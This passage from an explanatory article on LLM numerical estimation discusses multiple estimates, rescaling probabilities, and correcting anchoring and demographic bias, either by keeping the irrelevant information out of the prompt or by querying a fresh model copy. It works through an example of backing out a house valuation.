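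Several estimates still seem to beat a single one on the two-group problems, but that result depends heavily on Gemma. With weights, Gemma's error fell by 31.5 points, while the average error of the other three models rose by 2.8.

Of the requests, the one for a short calculation worked best by far. It is easy to use when a problem has a correct method, such as a formula for combining probabilities. It helps less with marking an essay, where there is nothing to calculate.

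In a pilot by Jhang with four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini's error fell from 10.9 to 7.3 points when it committed to one estimate first and then listed five more in ascending order. But in a larger test on four other models, neither committing first nor listing in order had a reliable overall benefit.

When the model estimated the probabilities of three possible outcomes, it did better if the prompt didn't require them to add up to 100% and software rescaled them afterward. This reduced the average error from 8.7 points to 7.4 at no extra cost, but did not clearly make the model better at picking the most likely outcome.

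### Keeping the number out of the prompt

The simplest correction for anchoring is to leave the irrelevant number out of the prompt, which requires neither token probabilities nor scored examples. But many systems automatically add old scores, earlier answers or a user's guess to the prompt, so developers have to look for them.

Telling a model to ignore information is a poor substitute for leaving it out of the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, showed this with yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt did not mention race or gender. For GPT-4.1, the average gap was 3.9 on a log-odds scale. Telling the model to ignore race and gender raised the gap to 4.6, and telling it to answer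 as if it didn't know them raised it to 9.2. These instructions made the model favor particular groups less, but they also moved its answers further from the ones it gave without that information.

Even a cleaned-up copy of the case didn't help while the original stayed in the conversation. When the prompt included both and told GPT-4.1 to consider only the cleaned-up copy, the gap was 7.3.

The correction that worked was to send the prompt without the biasing information to a fresh copy of the model, then show its answer to the first copy, which mostly adopted it. Christian and Mazor tested this only on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B, and not on numerical anchors. If the biasing information is an irrelevant number, a developer can use the fresh copy's answer directly, which takes at most one extra call.

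Leaving a number out of the prompt is harder to justify when the number is also evidence, such as the asking price of a house the model is valuing. The developer can then treat the asking price like the market prices discussed under forecasting, by first getting the model's valuation without showing it the price and then combining the two numbers outside the model. Choosing how much weight to give each number requires records of how accurate both have been.

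Sometimes the number can't come out at all, because it is woven into a long document or the question makes no sense without it. The developer can then run the prompt again with the number somewhat higher and somewhat lower, and calculate the anchoring index from the two answers. If the asking price is $600,000, the index is 0.6 and the model values the house at $568,000, its valuation without the price would be about

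($568,000 − 0.6 × $600,000) / 0.4 = $520,000.

This calculation assumes that the model gives the number the same weight whatever its size. The T-shirt experiment showed that the weight can fall sharply as a number becomes less plausible, so the test numbers should be close to the real one.
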